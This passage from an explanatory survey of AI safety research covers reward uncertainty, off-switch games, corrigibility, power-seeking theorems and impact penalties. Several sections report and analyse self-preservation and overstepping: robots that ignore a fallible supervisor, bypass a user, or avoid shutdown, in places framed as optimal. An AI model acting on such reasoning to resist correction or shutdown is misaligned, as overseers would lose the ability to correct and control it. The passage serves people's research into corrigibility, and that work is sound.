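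In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) instead show the designer a few reward functions and ask which one produces the best behaviour in training. In their example, Alice's shopping agent has learned that she dislikes layovers but not how she feels about overnight flights. Her favourite flight doesn't reveal this, so the agent offers her two reward functions that ignore layovers. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Alice prefers the second, which shows that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight.

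The method picks the question with the highest expected information gain. This gain is the agent's uncertainty about the answer, minus the uncertainty it would still have if it knew the true reward, since people answer inconsistently. In tests with simulated users and a million candidate reward functions, questions chosen this way led to much lower regret in new environments than random questions or the original inverse reward design. After about five answers, even small random questions led to lower regret than the original method.

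Information gain can favour questions that don't change what the agent does. The answer that is right 80% of the time gives about 0.1 bits of information about the corridor goal, but the average-goal robot would go to A whatever it heard. Regan and Boutilier's strategy avoids much of this waste by focusing on rewards that affect the policies it is comparing.

Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't learn the value of a feature that is absent from the training environment, such as lava. Liampas addresses this by asking questions about batches of environments that the agent encounters during deployment. In his simulations, the agent identified the true reward function after 10 to 30 answers, while the original approach came close to optimal behaviour after about 50 but never fully identified the reward. To protect the agent in the meantime, one cautious planner subtracted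 the variance of the possible rewards from their average. While the reward was uncertain, it earned much less than a planner that used the average alone, and it caught up only once that planner had also become optimal. Liampas calls the extreme form of this problem "blindness to success", where the agent stays in states it considers safe and ignores its task.

*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) narrows the questions in another way. People may not mention a requirement if they expect every plan to meet it, so the method treats a state as a possible unstated goal only if every successful plan in the user's own model of the task must pass through it.

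### Learning the goal by watching

An assistant can often work out a person's goal without asking. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) study an assistant that sees everything a user does but not the user's goal. They prove that finding the assistant's best policy is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a predictable effect. PSPACE-complete problems are thought to be harder than NP-complete ones.

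A simple method works well if the user can ignore unhelpful suggestions without penalty. The assistant discards every goal that the user's actions have ruled out. For each action, it then adds up the prior probabilities of the remaining goals under which that action is acceptable, and it suggests the action with the highest total. Each rejected suggestion eliminates at least half of the remaining probability, so the user rejects at most $\log_2(1/p(g))$ suggestions, where $p(g)$ is the prior probability of the true goal.

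With 1,000 equally likely goals, the assistant makes at most nine mistakes. If it instead gives one goal a probability of 99.9% and divides the rest equally among the others, it makes no mistakes when the favourite is the true goal and at most ten when it is not, because the user's first rejection rules out the favourite. Treating all goals as equally likely improves the worst case by only one mistake. Hedging matters little here because mistakes are harmless and help the assistant identify the goal.

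Fern and colleagues tested assistants with 12 graduate students. In a game where the assistant opened doors, it saved users just over half of the minimum number of actions they would have needed alone. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. In a cooking game, the better of two assistants saved 64%. The researchers didn't let it pour ingredients into the bowl, because users couldn't undo that step.

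How much an action reveals about a person's goal depends on what the person would have done under the other goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows this with a game in which a robot helps a person build one of two block shapes. If both shapes start with the same block in the same place, the robot can't learn from the first move which shape the person wants.

### Why uncertainty can make an agent accept correction

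An order to stop is also evidence about the goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide.

Suppose the robot is about to enter a room. It believes that entering is worth 1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1, because the patient inside might be in isolation. A supervisor knows whether the patient is in isolation. Entering immediately is worth 0.4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot lets the supervisor decide, it enters only when entering is good, so its average value is 0.9. It therefore gains 0.5 on average by leaving its off switch working.

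Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring is never worse than the other choices if the person acts rationally, based on the true value. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that replaced its uncertainty with the mean reward of 0.4 would miss this benefit, because that shortcut is valid only when the robot can't learn anything about the goal.

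The argument relies on averages, and the worst-case rules give different results. Under the maximin rule, deferring and switching off tie in this example, because both have a worst return of 0. If the supervisor might wrongly approve the action, the maximin robot prefers to switch itself off. The minimax-regret robot strictly prefers to defer to a reliable supervisor, because deferring has zero regret in either case.

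### When the reason to accept correction fails

A robot may do better by ignoring a supervisor who makes mistakes. If the supervisor makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, deferring is worth $0.9-1.4e$, so the robot should enter without permission once $e$ exceeds about 36%. That threshold falls to about 5% if the robot is 99% sure that entering is good, and to zero if it is completely sure. A robot that keeps learning about its goal therefore becomes less willing to accept correction from a fallible person.

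A robot can be right not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that infers their preferences can always do better than one that follows their orders literally. But the robot's confidence may be mistaken. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that uncertainty is necessary for a robot to keep its off switch when the person is boundedly rational, and warns against using machine learning models that ignore uncertainty.

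In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced the value of its work, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

The designer can also get the candidate set wrong. If the robot assigns zero probability to entering the room being harmful, it will treat every order to stop as the supervisor's mistake. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes scenarios in which errors in the reward model remove the incentive to follow shutdown commands. Carey argues for systems whose obedience depends on something easier to check than an entire prior, such as one small verified module.

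The robot may also know something that the person does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant with code for deleting files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code fits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Operating system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
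|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always defers, the user's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, which earns 1 on average. The pair can earn 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and defers only about modern code. So the assistant sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational user, even though both have the same goal. If the assistant could tell the user which kind of code it had, the user could make every decision and they would earn 2.

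Garber and colleagues prove that partial fixes, such as giving the user more information or allowing the user and assistant limited communication, can make the assistant defer less often. Like the original game, their model assumes that asking carries no penalty. In the hospital example, the robot would stop deferring to a perfect supervisor if each decision carried a penalty of more than 0.5.

Because of these conditions, some researchers don't want an agent's corrigibility, meaning its acceptance of human correction, to depend on its uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) replaces the single reward with a few separate rewards, ranked by priority, and proves that this guarantees corrigibility in a version of Garber and colleagues' game.

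### Keeping options open and gaining power

An agent that keeps many goals within reach might also gather resources or avoid being switched off, because both help with many goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives this concern a formal basis. It defines a state's power as the average, over a distribution of reward functions, of the best return the agent can get from that state, excluding the current state's reward and rescaling for the discount. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, power is 1/2 for an agent stuck in one state and 2/3 for an agent that can choose freely between two.

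The main argument is about symmetry. Suppose a robot at a junction can go left to one room or right to two, and will stay in the room it chooses. Any three different rewards can be assigned to the rooms in six ways, and four of these put the best reward on the right. The optimal policy therefore goes right for most assignments. Being switched off is like the single room on the left. If an agent maximises its long-run average reward and can end up in 100 different final states, one of which is being off, staying on is optimal for 99% of the ways to assign different rewards to those states.

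The theorem counts reward functions, so it doesn't show how likely designers are to choose each one. If everyone knows that the best room is on the left, the optimal policy always goes left. The theorem also concerns optimal policies, which training may not produce. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to many other decision procedures, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes.

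This differs from hedging because each agent in the theorem knows its own reward function, and only an observer trying to predict the agent's behavior is uncertain about it. A robot that hedges between A and B only needs to keep those two rooms within reach, so it has no use for a key to a third room.

The difference shrinks as the candidate set grows. In their 2022 model, where the goal is announced later, Turner and colleagues use the same definition of power to measure the agent's ability to serve future goals, averaged over the designer's prior. If the designer treats almost any state as a possible goal, the agent has a reason to gain power in general until it learns the true goal. They warn that such an agent might prevent people from correcting it, or travel too far away for them to reach it. Their model doesn't capture this danger, because the announcement comes at a fixed rate whatever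 the agent does.

### Penalising changes in what the agent can do

One response is to penalise the agent for changing its ability to pursue other goals. *Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, uses the reward

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i^*(s,a)-Q_i^*(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

Here $Q_i^*(s,a)$ is the best return under the $i$th of $n$ auxiliary reward functions if the agent takes action $a$ now, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. AUP penalises gains as well as losses, whereas a method that rewards the agent only for preserving future tasks could still encourage it to gain more power.

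Turner and colleagues tested AUP in two small grid worlds where the agent was told its true goal after ten steps. In one, the shortest route pushed a crate irreversibly into a corner. Across 1,000 random true goals, the AUP agent did better than an ordinary agent 78% of the time. In the other, the agent had to avoid bumping into a person, and AUP did better only 49% of the time. In both worlds, AUP did much better when the true goal penalised the side effect and only slightly worse when it rewarded the side effect.

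These tests don't show whether AUP would stop an agent from gaining power. When the researchers removed the absolute value, so that the formula penalised gains but rewarded losses, the agent behaved the same way. Turner and colleagues also say that choosing the baseline, which here is doing nothing, still depends more on judgement than on established rules.

A designer can also add a goal to the candidate set under which the action is harmful. Suppose taking a master key would raise the corridor robot's return by 0.2 under goals A and B, but lower it by 5 under a third goal with a probability of 1%. The average-goal robot takes the key, for an average gain of about 0.15. The maximin robot leaves it, because waiting at M without the key guarantees 0.6 under all three goals. This protection works only if the designer thinks of the harmful case, whereas the pessimistic agent that Cohen and Hutter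 proposed can avoid unprecedented actions that nobody listed.
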